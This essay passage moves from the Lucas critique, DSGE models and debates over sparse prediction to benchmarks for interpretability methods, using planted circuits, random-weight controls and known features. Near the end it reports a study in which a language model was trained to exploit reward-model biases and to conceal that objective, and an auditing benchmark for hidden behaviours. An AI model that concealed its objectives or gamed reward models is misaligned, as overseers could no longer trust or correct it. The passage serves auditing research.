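Suppose u* is 5, b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. If inflation turns out to be 4 per cent, unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 2), or 4 per cent. Firms can sell at higher prices than their workers allowed for, so they hire more. Once people expect 4 per cent, they build it into their wages, and unemployment returns to 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 4), or 5 per cent, while inflation stays at 4. To hold unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to keep inflation two points above what people expect, so inflation would have to rise from 4 per cent to 6, then to 8, as expectations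 caught up.

An economist could easily miss this in the data. As long as people expect 2 per cent inflation, the equation reduces to u = 6 − 0.5π, and if she fitted that line she would forecast unemployment perfectly every year. She would also conclude that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would keep unemployment at 3 per cent. But her constant of 6 depends on people expecting 2 per cent. Once the new policy leads them to expect 6 per cent, the line becomes u = 8 − 0.5π, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

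In Lucas's own version, which deals with output, the slope changes too. He imagined producers in many separate markets, who each see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If the price rises, customers may want more of the product, which is a reason to make more of it, or all prices may be rising, which is not. The best guess is that a fraction

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of an unexpected rise is particular to the producer's own market. Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, producers treat half of an unexpected rise as a reason to make more. If erratic policy then makes σ² nine times as large, the fraction falls to a tenth, so the same surprise raises output by only a fifth as much. A government that exploits the relation with repeated surprises therefore weakens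 it.

Expectations can greatly change the effect of a policy. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a 1962 American tax credit for investment affected firms, assuming that firms regarded the credit as permanent. Lucas worked out what would happen if firms expected it to come and go. They would hurry to buy equipment while it lasted, so introducing it would have a larger effect than introducing a permanent credit. The effect is about seven times as large if governments offer the credit often but always briefly, and about 4.5 times as large if it is off for five years on average and then on for one. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce these figures somewhat.

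He granted that the models of his day forecast well in the short term. But he noticed that forecasters refitted their equations often, ignored data from before 1947, and shifted the constant in an equation whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. These habits make sense if people's behaviour keeps changing. They help keep short-term forecasts accurate, but a model that needs such adjustments to forecast well may still be useless for predicting what a new policy will do. Similarly, a correlation that researchers find in a neural network's internals may no longer hold once developers train the network against it.

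Lucas proposed treating a policy as a rule that people know, and studying how their behaviour varies with the rule. Economists could then compare rules, though they still could not predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

Many Keynesian economists accepted Lucas's logic but doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. They tested for the shifts in behaviour he had predicted, and attributed most of the rise to other causes, such as the price of oil. His argument establishes that a relation can change when policy does, but evidence is needed to determine how much a particular relation changes.

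### Models built on preferences and constraints

One early response kept the existing models and changed only how people in them form expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied this method to two American models, and simulated what would happen if the money supply grew at various constant rates and people anticipated the results. Other economists rebuilt their models from what people want and what they can afford. Economists call the result a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In a typical one, each household chooses how much to consume and work so as to maximise

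E Σₜ βᵗU(cₜ, hₜ)

subject to its budget. E stands for the household's expectation, U for its satisfaction in quarter t, cₜ for its consumption and hₜ for its hours of work. The number β measures patience. If β is 0.99, satisfaction a year from now counts for 0.99⁴, or 96 per cent, of the same satisfaction today. Firms maximise profits, and the central bank sets interest rates by a rule that everyone knows. To study a new policy, an economist changes the rule and works out everybody's best response to it, leaving tastes and technology as they were.

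DSGE models have forecast about as well as the alternatives, but neither has forecast very well. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak compared a leading DSGE model with a purely statistical model and with the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, for a period that began in 1992. The DSGE model did about as well as the other two, but none of the three predicted much of the movement in inflation or growth. One possible reason is that the Federal Reserve was offsetting the disturbances it could foresee, which would leave only the unforeseeable ones in the data.

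The standard models were poorly suited to the financial crisis of 2008 because they had no banks that could fail. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide later took a version with imperfect credit markets and gave it the data available at the end of 2008. It predicted a sharp fall in output and a modest fall in inflation, which is close to what happened. All its components had existed before the crisis, but the economists chose them knowing that credit had turned out to matter.

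A change of policy is a harder test for a model, because the supposedly fixed numbers in it have to stay fixed. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested this by fitting a model to American data and letting some of those numbers drift over time. The ones that describe how firms set prices moved with inflation. Many DSGE models assume that a firm has a fixed chance each quarter of being able to change its price. If that chance is one in four, a price lasts a year on average. That may be tolerable when inflation is 2 per cent, but at 10 per cent a firm that waits a year loses about a tenth of its price in real terms, so it has good reason to change prices more often. The chance of a price change then depends on policy, and the model has the same fault that Lucas found in earlier models.

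If everyone had immediately believed in the American central bank's campaign against inflation after 1979, πe would have fallen together with π and unemployment would have stayed near u*. Inflation did fall, from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8 per cent during that time. A defender of the theory can reply that people did not believe the central bank, which may well be true. But if nobody measures expectations, the theory fits a fall in inflation equally well whether or not unemployment rises. The same objection applies to Hayek's pattern predictions, and it is one reason why economists now survey people about the inflation they expect.

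Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own strategy is open to his critique. Economists who compare two policy rules usually treat the switch between them as a surprise, after which people expect the new rule to last for ever. But people who have seen one switch should allow for the possibility of another, and should have allowed for the first before it happened. Grossman proposes modelling policy makers' choices as well as everyone else's. This may improve forecasts, but it leaves less room for advice, because a model that already predicts what the government will do leaves no choice open for an adviser to influence.

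### Few predictors or many

Economists who only want a forecast can put up with a relation that has no causal meaning, as long as it lasts until the forecast comes due. They still have to decide how many variables to use. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked whether economic data favour sparse models, with a few strong predictors, or dense ones like the polygenic score for height. They studied six well-known datasets:

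| Dataset | What they predicted | Possible predictors | Observations | Did the data favour a few-term model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | No: about 30 terms, but no clear set of 30 |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth of countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 | No: all 60 did best |
| Finance 1 | Yearly return on US shares, less that on Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | No: the data said little about the number |
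| Finance 2 | Monthly returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | No: an intermediate number, but no clear set |
| Micro 1 | Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Yes |
| Micro 2 | Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | No: all 138 did best |

Such a study can easily assume its own answer. With many predictors and few observations, a model that places no limits on the predictors' effects will fit the noise and forecast badly. One way to prevent this is to drop most of the predictors. Another is *shrinkage*, which keeps them but pulls their estimated effects towards zero. If a method can only drop predictors, its best models will have few terms even when many predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues therefore used a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data, with a separate number for each approach. Each predictor has an effect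 with probability q, and the size of that effect is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance proportional to γ². So q controls how many predictors matter, and γ² controls how large their effects tend to be.

They gave every value of q between 0 and 1 the same prior probability. They did the same for the share of the variation that the predictors jointly explain, which is roughly

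R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1)

where k is the number of possible predictors. With k = 100, five predictors with fairly large effects (q = 0.05 and γ² = 0.2) give an R² of one half. So do a hundred predictors with small ones (q = 1 and γ² = 0.01). The prior does not favour either description, and the data can decide between them.

Only micro 1 was clearly sparse. Its model included the square of a state's income 65 per cent of the time, the next most common predictor about 10 per cent of the time, and the others much less often. In macro 1, the best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but many different sets of 30 did almost equally well, probably because many of the indicators carry similar information. Giannone and colleagues also tested forecasts on data they had held back. For macro 1, they fitted the model to data from the 1960s and forecast 1970, then repeatedly added a year of data and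 forecast the next year, making 45 forecasts in all. Averaging over models of all sizes generally gave better forecasts than averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in micro 1. Using only the single best small model usually gave even worse forecasts.

They also simulated data in which they knew how many predictors had an effect. When all 100 did, the lasso, a popular method that sets many effects to exactly zero, found far too few of them. Their own method came much closer, except that it also tended to find too few when the predictors together explained very little.

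Fava and Lopes (2020) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the result depends on the prior. A bell-curve prior centred on zero makes very small effects likely, and the method can hardly distinguish a model with a very small effect from one without it, because the two fit almost equally well. They reanalysed all the datasets except finance 2, adding two columns of random numbers to each as extra predictors. In micro 1 the method almost always left these columns out. In macro 2 it included each about 55 per cent of the time, and in finance 1 it included one of them 71 per cent of the time, more often than most of the real predictors.

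Fava and Lopes then replaced the bell-curve prior with one that has heavier tails, which makes a few large effects more plausible. In macro 1, only 7 of the 130 predictors entered the model more than half the time. In micro 2, the number fell from 106 to 30. An economist who started from the heavier-tailed prior might well have called macro 1 sparse.

The random columns most weaken the finding for macro 2, where the original analysis had seemed to favour using all the predictors. With 90 countries and 60 predictors, macro 2 may have too little data to establish whether that is right. The criticism applies less to the forecasting test, which does not depend on how one interprets the inclusion probabilities, and Fava and Lopes did not repeat that test with their own prior. They write that they do not contradict the original conclusion that the evidence for models with few terms is generally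 weak. Giannone and colleagues had acknowledged that their method might perform badly if the prior was a poor fit. Both analyses found a short list of relevant predictors in micro 1. Fava and Lopes also report one in finance 1, but only with the heavier-tailed prior.

Even for micro 1, the case for sparsity is less secure than it looks. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) re-examined three studies that relied on sparse methods, one of which uses the micro 1 data on abortion and crime. Some of the control variables in these data are redundant, so a researcher has to drop a few, and there are about three trillion ways to do so. The choice doesn't affect the estimate in ordinary regression. With the sparse method, however, the estimated fall in violent crime for a typical difference in abortion rates between states ranged from 11 to 22 per cent across a random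 sample of these choices. Two statistical tests that Kolesár and colleagues devised also tended to reject sparsity in all three studies. They were asking which controls a causal estimate needs, which is a stricter question than which variables help a forecast, so the two findings for these data can both be right.

A sparse model, which uses only a few variables, may also forecast well when the outcome depends on many. According to *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025), the model's predictions can be stable even though the selected variables are not. If ten indicators rise and fall together, for example, any one of them can stand in for the rest, and a small change in the data may decide which one the method picks. The short list is useful to someone who wants to measure only a few things, but it does not show what causes the outcome.

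Whether a model is sparse also depends on which variables it uses. If a single hidden factor, such as overall demand, drives a hundred indicators, a forecast needs many small terms when it uses the indicators but only one when it uses the factor. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) develops a method for dense models of this kind. Some dense models may therefore have a short description at a higher level, as a gas does. But Giannone and colleagues warn that, after seeing the data, one can always find a combination of variables that makes a model sparse, so a sparse description is meaningful only if the researcher chose the variables in advance.

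Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, built share portfolios from up to 432 million candidate factors, using 180 months of data at a time. Their sparse method can always build a portfolio from at most 180 of these factors. It did worse than a dense method until the number of candidates became enormous, and then slightly better, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 3.59 against 3.53. However, each factor weights shares by the sine or cosine of a random mixture of firms' characteristics, so nobody could use even a list of 180 to explain why some shares earn more than others.

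### Natural experiments

Economists can often measure the effect of one cause without knowing the rest of the system. Kolesár and colleagues explain that a regression has a causal meaning only if the differences in treatment that remain after accounting for the controls are as good as random. This assumption is hard to defend when there are hundreds of possible controls. In a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control exposes one group to a change but not a similar group.

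In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after. The average restaurant in New Jersey went from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time-equivalent workers, and in Pennsylvania from 23.33 to 21.17. Their estimate of the effect is the difference between the two changes:

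(21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 2.75 workers

A recession or a change in the price of beef would have affected both states, so subtracting one state's change in employment from the other's removes its effect without a model. The method assumes that employment in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Other economists disputed the result using payroll records, and Card and Krueger's later work with official data found little effect in either direction, which still contradicted the expectation of a clear loss of jobs.

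Random assignment can also come from an institution. According to Giannone and colleagues, Chen and Yeh, in the study behind micro 2, relied on American appeal courts assigning judges to cases at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of panel rules for the property owner in 60 per cent of cases and another kind in 40 per cent, and that property prices later grow by one percentage point more where the first kind sat. Chance decided which panel sat where, so if the panels affect prices only through their rulings, each ruling for an owner adds 1/0.2, or five, percentage points to price growth. The researcher has to predict rulings from the judges' characteristics, but the prediction can be dense because the causal conclusion comes from the random assignment.

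Such an estimate applies only to rulings that depended on who the judges were, not to easy cases that every panel would have decided the same way. Likewise, the New Jersey result comes from a 19 per cent rise in the minimum wage, so it is poor evidence about the effects of doubling it.

A policy's effects may also change when a government applies it everywhere. In a randomised experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, young pupils learned more in small classes. California cut class sizes statewide in 1996 and suddenly needed many more teachers, so schools hired people with little experience. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that smaller classes helped there, but the new teachers' inexperience cancelled part of the gain. The Tennessee experiment could not have shown this, because it was too small to cause a shortage of teachers.

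Comparing regions has a related weakness when the question is about a whole country. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated that an extra dollar of military spending in an American state raises its output by about $1.50 relative to other states. But if the spending also leads the central bank to raise interest rates, the higher rates reduce output in every state. If that loss is the same everywhere, it cancels out of the comparison, whatever its size. Nakamura and Steinsson therefore needed a model of the whole economy to draw conclusions about national spending from their result.

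Expectations limit what a natural experiment can show, even when the place and scale stay the same. Suppose that after five years without an investment credit, a government offers one for a single year to firms chosen by lottery. Comparing them with the other firms would correctly measure the effect of that credit. But by Lucas's calculation, an economist who used the result to predict the effect of a permanent credit would overestimate it by a factor of about 4.5.

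## Artificial networks with known mechanisms as tests of interpretability methods

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can build a network with a known mechanism and check whether their methods recover it, whereas economists can't build a country to test theirs. The researchers can write a short program, turn it into a network and run the tools of mechanistic interpretability on it, much as Jonas and Kording ran the tools of neuroscience on a chip. They can also run the same tools on a network that has learned nothing, a comparison the chip study lacked.

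### Compiled and planted circuits

Most current language models are transformers, so the test networks are too. The two main kinds of component in a transformer are *attention heads*, which move information between positions in a text, and *MLP blocks*, which transform the information at each position separately.

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformers. The compiler sets every weight without any training, so researchers know what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the sequence x, a, x, x, the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The network needs only two components: an MLP block that marks each position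 with 1 if the symbol is x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer that averages the marks up to the current position.

Compiled weights look quite different from those of a trained network, so a tool might work on one and fail on the other. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues addressed this with InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to follow a given circuit. The training procedure runs the network on two inputs and copies one component's activity from the second run into the first. The output should then change exactly as it would after the same change to the matching variable in the RASP program. In the example above, changing the second mark from 0 to 1 should change the last output from 3/4 to 1. The training also penalises the network when components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks, but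 the circuit is still known.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test whether language models can explain a circuit when told where it is. The circuits are tiny, averaging about two components each (163 in all). Four language models ran experiments on each component, then described its role and chose one of five labels for it. The best model chose the right label 79 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common label. The written descriptions were worse, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct description earns half a mark. Most of the failures came from badly planned tests and code that did not run, so the stronger language models released since may do better.

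### What the benchmark scores

Finding the circuit in the first place is a separate problem. To compare methods for doing it, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its first contest, a method ranks a network's connections by their importance to a task. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a circuit, the benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections and replaces the signals on all the others with signals from a changed sentence that has a different answer. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

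f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is how strongly the whole network prefers the original answer to the changed one, m(C) is the same preference when only the circuit C is intact, and m(∅) is the preference when nothing is. If these are 4, 2 and −4, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect.

The method that did best overall estimates the effect of replacing each connection's signal, because actually replacing them one at a time would take too long in a large network. It multiplies the change in the signal by the average slope of the output with respect to that signal, taken over several steps between the original sentence and the changed one. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it scored 0.03, where lower is better and a random ranking scored 0.75. On harder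 school science questions in a model about seventy times larger, it scored 0.22.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to follow a known circuit for the Mary and John task, so they could measure how often each method ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Guessing would be right half the time. The best method was right 81 per cent of the time, and the overall winner 71 per cent. A cruder method was right 78 per cent of the time, although it had done much worse than the winner on GPT-2 (0.29 against 0.03). Replacing one connection at a time and measuring the exact effect gave the best score on GPT-2, but was right only 28 per cent of the time on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that the effects of single replacements may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Fakhar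 and Hilgetag ran into the second problem when they disabled parts of their game-playing network one at a time. One known circuit is weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it is a reason to doubt that the most faithful circuit is always the true one.

The second contest starts from a guess about the algorithm a model uses. Suppose the model adds by carrying a one, as children learn to. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. A researcher who thinks she has found the carry signal can test this by copying it from the second sum into the first. If she is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search did best on average. It uses the guessed algorithm to search for directions in the network's activity that make such swaps work. It did well on several multiple-choice tasks, where the variable was the position of the right answer. On the carry,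 no method did better than chance in one model, and the best result in another was 65 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

The poor result for the carry is hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the carry variable, or the model may add without one. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only in a network with a known mechanism.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that opened the benchmark to outside teams. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Some averaged the rankings of several older methods, and others discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. The gains were modest. On multiple-choice questions in a small model, for example, the score improved from 0.05 to 0.04, where lower is better. The paper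 lists no score on the planted circuit for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether the improved circuits are closer to the real ones.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. The score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the probabilities that the whole network gives to each possible answer. They took fourteen circuits, ten of them from InterpBench, and made altered versions by swapping some connections for others, keeping the size the same. They then compared the circuits in pairs, judging the better one by how often it gave the same answer as the whole network on new prompts.

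When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two altered InterpBench circuits got the better score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, this happened in up to 70 per cent of pairs. For one task with zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 72 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. When this happened, the circuit with the better score matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

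Some of the milder disagreements have a harmless explanation. If the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 is almost perfect by the first measure but wrong by the second. A gap of 61 points needs another explanation. Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the signals outside a circuit gives the parts inside it inputs they would never normally receive, so the score partly measures how well the circuit handles unusual inputs. They restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, and the wrong preference reversed in 96 of them. Their own measure has a similar weakness, because they also replaced the outside signals when counting matching answers.

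### Sparse autoencoders on known features

Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features, and generated artificial activity with about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the features. In the more realistic version, where some features are much more common than others, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

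An autoencoder can reconstruct the activity fairly well with so few features by learning the most common ones and approximating the rest. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9 per cent of features account for roughly 59 per cent of all feature activations. This is a problem for a safety inspector, since a dangerous behaviour may depend on a feature that is rarely active.

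When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation. However, real features are probably not independent random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data in which features form hierarchies and tend to occur together. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of this data with 16,384 known features to check whether the usual quality scores agree with an autoencoder's true quality.

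### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

A network with random weights can serve as a control for interpretability methods, as a dead salmon did for fMRI. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some kinds of map changed completely, as they should. Others still outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

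Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on the activity of ordinary language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activity of copies with random weights. Language models then scored each feature by describing the text that activates it and using the description to judge whether marked words really activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

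The random networks probably score well because language itself is regular. Even with random weights, a network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and the feature is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained network random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word i, the spread of the activity is

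H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds to a single word has a spread of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in random networks. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still transforms its input, and that the autoencoders may describe this transformation correctly. Taking a high score as evidence of something the network had learned would be a mistake.

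Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether changing features changes the right facts, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. But the 37-degree limit leaves considerable room for learning, because a random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given feature, and training could turn it more than a third of the way towards that feature. The similar results are therefore stronger evidence against the scores as measures than against autoencoders.

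In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues propose making such comparisons routine. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and counts the copies, k, that score at least as well. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 100 random copies and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity. A probe could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but it did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third test, of where places are on the map, the word representations that enter the network already contained much of the information, but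 by the last layers the trained network held clearly more of it than copies with random layers did.

A result can fail this test even when the layer contains the information, since much of that information may simply be in the words. Passing shows only that training made a difference, and a wrong explanation can pass. A network trained to reproduce a large random lookup table would provide a harder test. Its behaviour would be learned but would have no short account, so a researcher who found a simple circuit for all of it would know that her method had given a wrong answer.

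### Several explanations for one network

A method can also pass every test and still leave more than one explanation standing. The function XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can be written as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Both formulas are right for all four inputs:

| a | b | a or b | a and b | First formula | a and not b | b and not a | Second formula |
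|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so the outputs alone don't show which one a device uses. If it uses the first formula, disabling the step "a and b" makes it wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1. If it uses the second, disabling either intermediate step makes it wrongly output 0 for one of the two input pairs in which a and b differ.

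The steps in a trained network are not labelled. In another 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions like this one and examined every candidate explanation. Many were incompatible with one another but met the usual standards equally well. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many circuits remained even after they kept only those that were both faithful and as small as possible. This goes further than the degeneracy in the crab and the fly, because here the incompatible explanations are of a single network whose every weight is known.

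One reply is that researchers can use better interventions to choose among the explanations. The same paper gives a minimal example. An input X, which is 0 or 1, goes to two components, A and B, which both copy it. The output Y is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting either component to 0 makes no difference, because the other still carries the signal. So "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" are all perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But if a researcher sets X to 0 and forces A to 1, the real output is 1, while the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

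In this example the researcher knows which interventions to try. In a large network, two pathways may back each other up only for certain inputs, and nobody has a list of the interventions that would separate them.

Méloux and colleagues favour another reply, that an explanation needs to be right only for a stated purpose. The researcher says beforehand which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how she will measure its errors. Which explanations do best is then a matter of fact. Any of the three circuits above is enough for predicting Y from X, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to know about both components, since removing either one alone changes nothing. If several explanations still tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them.

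This is sensible, and it is compatible with the idea that the network has one true algorithm. It is less useful to a safety inspector, who needs to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has listed, because two explanations that give the same answers to every question so far may give different answers to the next one.

### Lindsay's warning and hidden objectives

Lindsay's warning that hand-picked tests favour methods for finding simple mechanisms applies to InterpBench. Its circuits come from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, so each has a short mechanistic account. In the benchmark's second contest, the researchers supply the algorithm, and the methods only have to locate it in the network. A method that does well on such tests may find short accounts where they exist, but the tests can't show how often large trained networks have them.

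The warning applies more to a method's successes than to its failures, because a method that fails on a simple system will probably fail on a complicated one too, as Lazebnik argued using the example of a radio. The most useful results so far from networks with planted mechanisms are therefore the negative ones, such as the missing features and the preference for worse circuits. Studies of ordinary trained networks have also given clear negative results. Lindsay cites several in which strongly tuned units mattered less to performance than neuroscientists tend to assume.

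She would be more impressed by a method that revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of. Researchers come closer to this when one team plants something in a large language model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Such exercises also address a doubt that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

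In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others described only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal that it was doing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

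The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. It is therefore unclear how much looking inside the network helped, and four teams are too few to settle the question anyway.

AuditBench, a larger follow-up in 2026, tested an AI agent with different sets of tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model many varied prompts and study its answers. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from documents than in those that had learned them from examples. The chocolate-loving model had learned about reward models from documents, so it may have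 been an easier case than a model that picks up an unwanted aim during ordinary training.

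## Large language models: which behaviours have yielded a short account

Researchers planted the mechanisms in most of these test networks, so they knew beforehand that a short account existed. They don't know this about an ordinary language model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that there is probably no short account to find, and that researchers should plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail. Researchers have nevertheless found short accounts of a few behaviours, mostly simple ones in small models, and some of these accounts have correctly predicted what a model would do in new conditions.

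### The case against short accounts

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain even their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a language model, which they consider similarly complex, works by steps a person could follow.

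They also base an argument on the size of the models. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation someone can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If anyone could compress a model that far, engineers could presumably build a much smaller one that does the same work. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

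A short description also tends to leave out rare cases. Some researchers think that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that failures often occur in these cases. An inspector using a summary that is right 99 per cent of the time could therefore miss the failures she is looking for.

Finally, they point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers saw a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handle one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts no longer did it as well, so other parts must also have been involved.

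### Facts and procedures

The size argument does not distinguish between facts and procedures in the weights. A phone book for a million people takes up tens of megabytes, but the instructions for using it fit in a sentence: open it in the middle, keep the half that contains the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Nobody can shorten the list of numbers much, but explaining how people look one up does not require it. A language model's weights also hold both facts and procedures, and we cannot tell from the size of the file how much of it is taken up by each.

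In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues found a short account of curve detection in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. The first units detect small patches of stripes, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. To check that the last units don't respond only to certain curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves, and found that colour and filling made no difference. One of the researchers then followed the description to set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

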